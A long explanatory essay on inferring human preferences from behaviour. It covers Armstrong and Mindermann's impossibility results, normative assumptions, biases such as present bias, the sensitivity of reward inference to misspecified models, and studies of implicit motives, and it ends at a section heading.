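| To lose | Plans backwards, and so plays as a weak player who wanted to win would | Lose as fast as possible |

A competent player who wants to lose is easy to rule out, because she would give away her queen and ignore a checkmate, while a novice who wants to win takes a checkmate when she sees one. But a player who wants to lose and plans backwards also takes the checkmate, because her planning always leads her towards the opposite of what she wants.

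Asking the novice what she wants does not show which explanation is right. She will say that she wants to win, but her answer is part of her policy, and all four explanations predict it. Under the last explanation, her answer is another backwards choice. Watching her in other circumstances does not help either, as Armstrong and Mindermann stress in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the NeurIPS version of their work. Cao and colleagues could recover a reward function from two environments only because they assumed that the observer already knew how the person makes choices.

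### How much a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a limit on how well a machine can avoid doing damage when it acts on its guess. They measure the damage as regret, the difference between the reward a policy obtains and the most any policy could have obtained. They show that every policy's worst-case regret, meaning its regret under the reward function that makes that regret largest, is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward.

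To see why, suppose the best policy under some reward function R scores 10 and the worst scores −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Under the reversed function, −R, every score changes sign. A machine whose policy scores 4 under R has a regret of 6 if R is what the person wants, and 14 if −R is. A machine that hedges and scores 0 has a regret of 10 either way. The two regrets always add to 20, so no policy can keep both below 10. Applying this reasoning to the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies gives the theorem. Since the person's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, observing that behaviour does not improve the guarantee.

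The theorem describes the worst case without implying that it is likely. An observer who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the novice wants to lose can help her win with almost no expected regret. The theorem implies only that the observer did not get those odds from her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Impossibility results like this are common in machine learning, where they are called No Free Lunch theorems. Without assumptions, past data can't be used to predict the next case. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, because some rule fits every continuation. The usual remedy is to favour simple rules, which makes 10 the best guess. One might hope that the same preference would favour the explanation that the player is weak and wants to win.

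Armstrong and Mindermann show that it picks out the wrong explanations about as readily. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Take the shortest program that produces any compatible pair. Running it yields the person's policy, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into any of three pairs that they call degenerate:

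- a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest.

The first two are the indifferent novice and the novice who wants exactly the moves she makes. The last is a novice who dislikes precisely those moves and always chooses what she likes least. All three are provably close to the minimum possible length, because each pair needs only a few lines beyond the shortest program.

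Rawat and Rust describe a case in economics that closely resembles the second pair. For a noisily rational person, an analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone chooses tea 75% of the time and coffee 25%, the rewards are −0.29 for tea and −1.39 for coffee. These rewards fit any observed behaviour perfectly, but only because the analyst treats whatever the person tends to do as rewarding in itself.

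Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that favouring simpler explanations does not reliably distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function has a reversed partner, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner flips the sign back before choosing. The two programs differ by little more than two minus signs. The explanation that a weak player wants to win is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the player wants to lose and plans backwards.

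An obvious objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is a single built-in command and the degenerate ones take pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take little code. This requirement seems fair, since ordinary languages meet it. The designer would also need to know the sensible explanation beforehand, so the language would only store it.

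Even among ordinary programming languages, the choice of language has some effect. The standard way of favouring simple hypotheses halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit of program, so a reversed pair ten bits longer than the original would start out about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on details of the language that have nothing to do with the person. If the wrong one were shorter, no amount of behavioural evidence could correct the error, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

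Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the degenerate pairs, though for two of them the proof assumes that the planner has access to the reward function's code. Limiting only the complexity of the wants favours the indifferent novice, who wants nothing. Requiring the wants and the planner to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture of them, such as a novice who is indifferent when she plays White and wants exactly the moves she makes when she plays Black.

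In practice, machine learning systems favour simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument in a series on value learning, says the proof does not clearly extend to every regularisation technique, but he regards it as suggestive evidence that they would fail too.

### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

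The degenerate pairs would be less of a worry if the sensible pair were even simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex. They cannot prove this because "sensible" (they write "reasonable") means compatible with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined those judgements. They note that such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

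They argue, in part, that a reasonable explanation must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one set of experiments, an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A behavioural model must specify how strong this "anchoring" effect is for each person and each kind of product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a reasonable explanation implies a figure for how far the person falls short of the best choice in every situation. In the degenerate pairs this figure is always zero, because the indifferent novice and the novice who wants exactly the moves she makes never fall short of the best choice.

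This does not yet establish the conjecture. A person's policy is very complex, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. If a short calculation could extract the details of the person's biases from the policy, the reasonable pair would be hardly any longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture therefore requires those details to be information beyond what the policy provides.

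"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a person's behaviour does not settle which of their actions are mistakes, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. These disagreements would be hard to explain if behaviour alone determined what was reasonable. It is less clear how much information judgments about mistakes add. Ten yes-or-no decisions about what to call a mistake would add only about ten bits to the shortest program that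 reproduces the person's behaviour, while thousands would make a program that also separates their values from their mistakes in a reasonable way much longer than that minimum.

Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple rule that derives preferences from behaviour and have not found one. They acknowledge that this is not proof, and it seems to me their weakest argument, since none of those people had anyone's complete policy or unlimited computing power.

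The conjecture is plausible but unproven. If it is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the degenerate pairs, but the proof about reversed pairs would still hold.

### Wants and beliefs

The patient who turned down the better treatment might have wanted to stay ill or might have misjudged the odds, and the same ambiguity arises in everyday choices. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains it. In the second case, he is reasoning correctly from a false belief.

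De Font-Reaulx suggests using Bayesian models of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. These models combine a person's behaviour with prior information about their values and beliefs. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies, but an observer is 90% sure from past experience that he prefers tuna, and people in this shop pick up the wrong can 5% of the time. The chance that Ben wanted tuna and took anchovies by mistake is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The chance that he wanted anchovies and took them is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. So he is about twice as likely to have wanted anchovies as to have taken them by mistake. If the observer had been 99% sure that he prefers tuna, the probability of a mistake would be about 84%.

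The calculation depends on the error rate and the observer's existing beliefs about Ben, both of which came from interpreting earlier behaviour. If the observer concluded that Ben hates anchovies from a face he once pulled while eating one, somebody had to decide what that face meant.

More observation helps with this ambiguity, though. If someone reads the label aloud and Ben puts the can back, he probably wanted tuna. This assumes he believes what he hears and acts on it sensibly, which few people would dispute.

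Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which two ordinary combinations of desire and belief lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money, has calculated the odds, and expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a lot of money, and thinks from his manner that he has the tens. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but neither explanation requires Alice to plan backwards or choose irrationally.

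People who knew Alice could probably find out by watching her play a hand in which she had seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires large assumptions about how she thinks. An observer could also examine her reasoning to see whether she is estimating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided they could identify which parts of her brain represent each.

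Rawat and Rust explain how economists deal with the same ambiguity. In an economic model of a person's decisions over time, the rewards, the discount factor, and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to are all unknown. In the earlier world of ten states and four actions, the policy's 30 numbers were too few to determine even the 40 rewards. The discount factor adds one unknown and the beliefs add 360, because each of the 40 combinations of state and action needs a probability for each of the ten possible next states, and only nine of those are free since they must add up to 1.

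A common solution is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world and use behaviour to infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. An observer who assumed it of Ben would conclude that he wanted anchovies, because it rules out the possibility that he was wrong about the can.

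Economists can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey describes, studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. They could then infer how servers believed each kind of serve affected their chances. It is reasonable to assume that a professional wants to win. It would also be reasonable to assume this of the chess novice, but the observer would then be assuming what they were trying to find out.

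### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Hardly anyone would wonder whether the novice plans backwards. So if the theorems meant that nobody could infer wants from behaviour, they would be false.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to human observers too, so people must be relying on shared starting points in addition to observation and simplicity. They call these starting points normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The name reflects a comparison with David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* don't imply what *ought* to be unless a further premise connects the two. In this comparison, the observed behaviour corresponds to the "is", the reward function to the "ought", and the planner to the connecting premise.

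I find this reply convincing, and it makes the result less bleak than it first appears. A machine would only have to do what humans already do, starting from similar assumptions that designers write in or that it absorbs from human language. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

People's success at understanding each other is also a limited guide to what a superintelligence would need. One reader of Armstrong's post argued that people understand each other mainly because they spend their time among others like themselves, and that random strangers would mostly puzzle each other. That probably goes too far, since de Font-Reaulx can predict a stranger's attitude to scorpions. But the argument fits Miller's finding that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

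### What normative assumptions look like

Another reader thought that a single observation could rule out the stranger explanations. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so any account on which he wanted to be stabbed was surely wrong. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a vast number of others remain. Anyone who added enough constraints to exclude them all would in effect have written the correct reward function by hand. The reader's test also relies on a normative assumption, because it works only if he was not choosing the action that least served his goals when he made the sandwich.

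A more general proposal from the same discussion is to assume that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. The chess novice loses less often than someone who moves at random, so if she wants to lose, she is doing worse than chance. The assumption therefore rules out the novice who wants to lose but plans backwards. It also rules out the indifferent novice, who has no preferences and so cannot do better than chance at satisfying them. It does not rule out the novice who wants to make exactly the moves she makes, because she always gets what she wants.

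The reader who made the proposal would exclude her too by requiring the wants to be simple, since a list of every move the novice would make in every position is far longer than "win the game". Together, the two requirements rule out every explanation in the table except the sensible one. However, the reader noticed that they tend to select simple instrumental goals. The novice is probably better at capturing pieces than at winning, and "capture pieces" is just as simple as "win the game". A machine that relied on these requirements might conclude that she plays to capture pieces, and help her take pawns while she lost the game.

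The assumption that people do better than chance can also be wrong. As another commenter pointed out, human actions may be making the future worse than random actions would, through effects nobody yet understands. A machine that assumed people were good at getting what they want would then have to infer that they wanted the worse future.

Researchers often build in normative assumptions by limiting which planners they consider. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a town with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars, and inferred both their tastes and their planning from the routes they took. Some of the simulated people were noisily rational, and others let a nearby doughnut shop divert them from their long-term plans. The method worked fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann say this is because it considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational.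 They don't mean this as a criticism, since some assumption was unavoidable. Even with only six planners, the method sometimes couldn't distinguish people whose choices were very noisy from people who failed to foresee their own temptations.

Economists also restrict the problem by fixing the reward of one action in each situation in advance. If they know the person's discount factor and beliefs, they can then work out all the other rewards from how often the person chooses each action. Rawat and Rust warn that fixing a reward this way is far from harmless. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still match past behaviour perfectly while getting the person's preferences wrong.

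Ruling out every absurd explanation of an agent's behaviour can still leave disagreement about what the agent wants. Armstrong imagines an agent with two buttons. It keeps pressing one until an outside observer presses a third button, marked X, and then it switches to the other. Each further press of X makes it switch again. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery, which forces the agent away from what it really wants. It might be like releasing the agent from tiresome social obligations, so that it can finally do what it wants. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent's complete program is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

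One commenter proposed that if pressing X lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, then X damaged the agent, and its earlier behaviour showed what it really wanted. The rule is clear and an observer could apply it, but Christiano's point about reproductive success counts against it. By the same standard, using contraception would be a malfunction.

Perhaps the most promising assumption is that people's judgements about one another's wants and mistakes are mostly right. It is short, and it would let a machine draw on an enormous number of human judgements. The machine would still need to recognise which statements express sincere judgements and decide whom to believe when they conflict. Letting each person judge their own mistakes avoids some of those conflicts, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook many of their own biases, and that their reports of what they value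 change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

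## Errors that come from a slightly wrong model of human choice

Even if designers agree on their normative assumptions and write a roughly correct behavioural model, people will sometimes choose differently from what it predicts. This mismatch is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate expect that some of it will always remain, so value learning depends on whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values.

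A bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, so it does not average out as a driver's random wrong turns do. An observer who treats it as noise is likely to mistake it for a preference.

### A smoker with a present bias

A hypothetical smoker gets pleasure worth 4 from a cigarette now and suffers harm worth 6 from it later. When choosing, the smoker gives later effects half weight. The harm then counts as only 3, so the cigarette seems worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the smoker lights up. Without the discount, the cigarette is worth 4 − 6 = −2.

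If the smoker's choices are also noisy, with β at 1, they will smoke on 73% of occasions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality without a present bias will infer from this figure that smoking has a value of 1, and is therefore good for the smoker. A machine that relied on this inference would help the smoker keep smoking. More observation makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Even medical knowledge may not correct the error, because an observer who knows that the harm is 6 can conclude that the pleasure is 7.

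The smoker's choices on the day before can reveal the error. The pleasure and the harm are then both in the future, so both count half, and tomorrow's cigarette is worth 2 − 3 = −1. A smoker who expects to give in would therefore pay up to 1 to have the cigarettes removed from the house, while someone who really gained 1 from each cigarette would pay nothing to have them removed.

Ordinary discounting cannot explain the payment either. Suppose the harm comes one day after the cigarette and every day of delay halves the weight of an outcome. The cigarette is still worth 4 − 3 = 1 when the smoker lights it, and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 the day before. With a constant discount factor, a bad option never becomes good just because time passes.

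### Inferring temptation from behaviour

The payment test works only if the smoker foresees the temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) distinguishes "sophisticated" people, who predict their own future choices correctly, from "naive" people, who expect to keep seeing things as they do today. A naive smoker thinks tomorrow's cigarette is a bad idea, expects to turn it down, and so sees no reason to pay, but smokes it the next day. An observer who saw only the smoking and the refusal to pay could easily conclude that the smoker was content to smoke.

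The paper models present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of an outcome by 1 plus the delay. If the delay is measured in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110.

Evans and colleagues applied this model to people walking around the simulated town of cafés and doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes. A plain preference for doughnuts explains her route badly, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Their program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.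 Beth, who is sophisticated, avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café.

In another test, Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without present bias infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the trip there included a detour that looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% also chose the café, which is only weak support for the program's inference.

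People recognised temptation more clearly when they knew more about the person. The researchers told 120 participants that the person knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Groups of 31 and 40 people without this information more often suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation, which fits only a narrow range of values.

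These experiments show that a program can interpret simple behaviour much as people do, but they cannot show that either interpretation is correct. Evans and colleagues say one priority for later work is to find a standard other than human judgement.

Even with a correct model of the smoker's bias, a machine would have to decide which of the smoker's judgements to serve. A cigarette is worth 1 at the moment of choice, −1 the day before, and −2 without discounting. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted figure as the person's preference. This seems right for someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop. But the earlier, calmer judgement isn't always the better one. Someone may plan every Monday to work through the weekend, then go to the beach with their children every Saturday instead. Their choices reverse in the same way as the smoker's, and a machine that always followed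 the earlier plan would keep them at their desk. Deciding which judgement expresses the person's values requires a normative assumption, which the payment for removing the cigarettes does not provide.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate. In their setup, a machine assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. The machine infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were true. The model tolerates the error if every reward function the machine could infer this way is close enough to the person's real one. How close it must be depends on whether the machine needs only the best policy or the correct ranking of all policies.

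| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policy matters | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy (the 2010 version) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and the observer assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 1, the observer infers a difference of 0.5 but still ranks tea above coffee.

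The machine can recover the best policy even if the person's mistakes are frequent and don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action is the most common one in every situation. The smoker fails this condition if the undiscounted figure is right, since they choose to smoke more often than not. A chess novice also fails it wherever she usually overlooks the strongest move. The machine therefore has no guarantee of recovering the best policy in situations where people usually choose badly, which are the ones where they most need help.

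Errors about discounting or the effects of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the machine's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, nothing can guarantee an error below 0.5. Two reward functions 0.5 apart are almost unrelated.

A student turns down a course that takes effort worth 100 now and brings a benefit worth 110 a year later. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the course is worth 99 − 100 = −1 to her. A machine that knows how much effort the course takes, but assumes her discount factor is 0.88, will infer a benefit of 112.5, because 0.88 × 112.5 is also 99. It will still predict her choice correctly. But if its designers later correct the discount factor to 0.9 and keep the inferred benefit, the machine will calculate that the course is worth 101.25 − 100 = 1.25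 to her and enrol her.

The error in this example is small because the observer knew the cost. In the worst case, the machine can infer enormous costs and benefits that almost cancel, as with the patients who might value a cure at 1,000 and illness at −990. A slight error in the cure rate then does as much damage as a slight error in the discount factor. The proofs cover any behavioural model that potential shaping or redistribution leaves unchanged, so many newer models would have the same weakness. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the machine assumes hyperbolic discounting.

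They also consider an observer who gets the person's behaviour slightly wrong, for instance after seeing only a limited number of choices. They prove that, for any behavioural model in which small changes in the rewards cause small changes in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error of this kind can make the inferred reward function almost as wrong as it could be. Suppose someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee and β is 1, so they choose tea 50.25% of the time. An observer who records 49.75%, half a percentage point less, will conclude that they prefer coffee.

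This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on people who barely care about any of the options, and getting their preferences wrong does them very little harm. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding reward functions this close to zero.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already reached a mixed answer to the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They showed that a small bias, chosen to do as much damage as possible, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. More reassuringly, they also showed that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. One important assumption is strong log-concavity. This means roughly that reward functions fit the data steadily and noticeably worse the further they are from the best one, so a small change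 in the data can move the best fit only a little.

Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often this assumption holds. The result also requires a single best-fitting reward function, which inverse reinforcement learning usually lacks. And Hong and colleagues measure error by comparing the rewards number by number, which can be misleading. For example, rewards of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee are very close to rewards of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee are far from rewards of 100 and 0, even though both rank tea first. The bound therefore supports the hope that better behavioural models will lead to better inferences, but only when the data clearly single out one reward function.

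### Learning biases from data

Designers could let the machine learn how people plan instead of choosing a bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain the appeal of this approach with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

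They tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the twelve kinds of agent, one was optimal and five had a bias: naive present bias, sophisticated present bias, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations to plan as the agent did.

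In one version, the network had the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer them for the other 1,000. In another, it had no true rewards. It first learned to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted its planning and its estimate of the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

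The network averaged 89.5% across the twelve agents when some rewards were known and 86.4% when none were. It averaged 79.7% when trained to assume noisy rationality instead, and 67.0% when trained to assume optimal choice. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network planned imprecisely, and in some cases this lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. For the optimal agent, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%.

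The exact planner assumed almost perfect choices, but it still scored between 96% and 99% for four of the five biased agents without noise. Its score fell to 8.7% with the noisily rational agent. In the mazes, being wrong about noise did far more harm than being wrong about these biases.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after they rearranged the walls of the maze. For the optimal agent, the results were:

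| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74% | 60% |
| Network with some known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning | 89% | 64% |
| Network with neither aid | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |

The network with neither aid predicted the agent's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It had to learn the planner and the rewards together without further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be impossible in general. The exact planner was the worst at prediction but the best at finding the rewards. Its measured accuracy was low partly because several moves are often equally good, and it may pick a different one from the agent. Still, designers who chose among these methods by predictive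 accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the rewards worst.

Shah and colleagues expected the loss from imprecise planning to shrink as neural planners improved. But a better planner would still need the two aids, which are hard to provide for real people. To supply known rewards, someone must say what a person wanted in thousands of cases, and starting from optimal planning assumes that people are nearly optimal. The method also assumes that a person has the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life.

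A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can try for one of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour does not show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. In simulations with many biases from psychology, Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrink as the models improve. This result is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, although it comes from simulated people whose true rewards and biases the researchers knew.

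### More realistic models of people

Work from 2026 uses less idealised models of human choice, including one that allows for changes in how far ahead people look. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may not care much about safety, or may have been thinking only about the next second. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring one reward function for people whose foresight changes with the situation. The method trains several policies on that reward function, each looking a different number of steps ahead, and then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

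They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. In episodes held out of the training data, the action it rated most likely matched the participant's 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight. But the two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the new one predicted people's actions better, with no sign that it described what they wanted any better. It is somewhat reassuring that the inferred rewards stayed consistent when the behavioural model changed, though both methods could share the same error.

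A second approach requires only a limit on how much people lose through their mistakes, not a description of how they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several people, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best they could do. Suppose two people share the same tastes, but one always drinks tea and the other always drinks coffee. If the tea drinker loses at most 1 unit of reward by their habit, coffee can be at most 1 unit better than tea. If the coffee drinker loses at most 2 units, tea can be at most 2 units better than coffee. Adding another person can narrow the range of possible rewards but never widen it.

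They prove that enough varied demonstrations can recover the reward functions under which the best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy methods and methods that rank the demonstrators from best to worst keep a fixed error, while the possible error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are high enough. An observer who assumed that the smoker loses at most 1 by lighting up would rule out the undiscounted value of −2 before looking at any behaviour. Setting the limit too high is safer, but the observer then learns less. For a robot operator, an engineer can estimate the limit from test results. For human values in general, estimating it would require knowing how far people fall short of what they want, which is part of what the observer is trying to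 find out.

People may also choose badly because they have not yet discovered what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before deciding that they like thrillers most. An observer who treated the early choices as settled preferences would get this person's tastes wrong.

They first assume only that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A viewer whose total loss is 20 after 100 films and 200 after 10,000 fits this description so far, since the average has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the viewer's last choice was the best one. When the situation never changes, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in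 total than the viewer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the size of a no-regret learner's rewards. A viewer who settles on thrillers may stop watching comedies whether they hate comedies or find them almost as good. A machine would need to know which is true if thrillers became unavailable, or if it had to weigh the viewer's taste against something else.

An observer can recover the viewer's preferences if the viewer's choices approach noisy rationality as the viewer learns. Such a viewer keeps watching the occasional comedy, and the early experiments make up a shrinking share of the record. As with tea and coffee, the long-run split then shows how much more the viewer values thrillers, provided the observer knows β and the viewer's own estimates approach the truth quickly enough.

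In both cases, the person experiences the true reward of each choice and learns from it. This is reasonable for films, since a viewer knows by the end whether they enjoyed one. The smoker feels the pleasure of a cigarette at once, but much of the harm may arrive decades and thousands of cigarettes later, so the habit can settle long before they have learned about the harm from experience.

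## Values that people cannot report

When an observer cannot tell from behaviour what someone wants, it can ask. The thriller fan could say whether comedies are unbearable or only second best, and the smoker could say whether they wish they could stop. This works if people know what they care about and are willing to say it. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s. Their results suggest that people's accounts of themselves leave out some of what motivates them, but it has been much harder to establish exactly what is missing.

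### Motives in stories and in questionnaires

In 1989 the psychologists David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that people have two separate sets of motives. Self-attributed motives are the ones people describe when asked, for example by agreeing with the statement "I enjoy difficult work". Implicit motives are lasting dispositions to seek particular kinds of satisfaction, and people cannot reliably report them. According to the theory, as summarised in *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013), implicit motives develop through emotional experience before a child can speak, and respond to the satisfactions a situation offers. Self-attributed motives develop later, through language, and consist of beliefs about oneself.

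Most of the research concerns three motives. People with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering challenges, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly relationships, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an impact on others.

A questionnaire cannot measure a motive that people cannot report, so researchers ask them to write stories instead. In the Picture Story Exercise, participants look at a picture of, for example, a ship's captain or a pair of trapeze artists, and spend a few minutes inventing a story about it. A trained scorer then counts signs of each motive. The scoring rules come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive and recorded how people's stories changed. In *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?* (Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues, 2009), a character who wants to seem sophisticated counts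 towards power, and two friends who are glad to see each other count towards affiliation.

If people knew their implicit motives, those who scored high on the stories would tend to score high on questionnaires too. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples, with 6,151 participants in total. The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.130, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.139 for achievement, 0.116 for affiliation and 0.038 for power, and the margin of error for power includes zero. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.130 means that someone with an above-average questionnaire score has about a 54% chance of an above-average story score. For power, the chance is 51%.

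How low a correlation must be to call the two kinds of motive independent is partly a matter of convention. Köllner and Schultheiss accept about 0.10 as independence in practice, following an analysis of impulsivity that found a correlation of 0.097 between self-reports and laboratory tasks. They consider 0.24, the figure for a similar comparison of attitudes, perhaps too high. Their own estimate of 0.130 is slightly above the lower figure, so people may have a little insight into their implicit motives.

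The low correlation matters because story scores do predict some behaviour. Schultheiss and colleagues describe a 1955 study in which story scores for achievement predicted how well people did on an anagram task. Questionnaire scores instead predicted how far people shifted their judgements of art towards an expert's. A machine that learns from behaviour could therefore pick up motives that people never mention.

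It is less clear that these motives are values. *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, a 1992 chapter by McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger, recounts that the researchers behind the 1955 study called the measure from stories the *need* for achievement and the measure from questionnaires *valuing* achievement. On that usage, only what people report counts as a value. If a value is anything a person cares about, an implicit motive can also count, but someone may be disposed to enjoy power without wanting more of it in their life.

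Asking people about their goals does not uncover implicit motives either. Rawolle and colleagues had 309 people in the United States and Germany describe a personal goal related to each of the three motives and rate their commitment to it. Commitment correlated with questionnaire scores for the same motive (0.15 to 0.31) but had no significant positive correlation with story scores. For power, the correlation with story scores was slightly negative (−0.12). An earlier study of 72 people found a correlation of about 0.40 between implicit motives and goals, but a study of 101 people that measured them the same way found no significant relationship.

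### Could the tests explain the gap?

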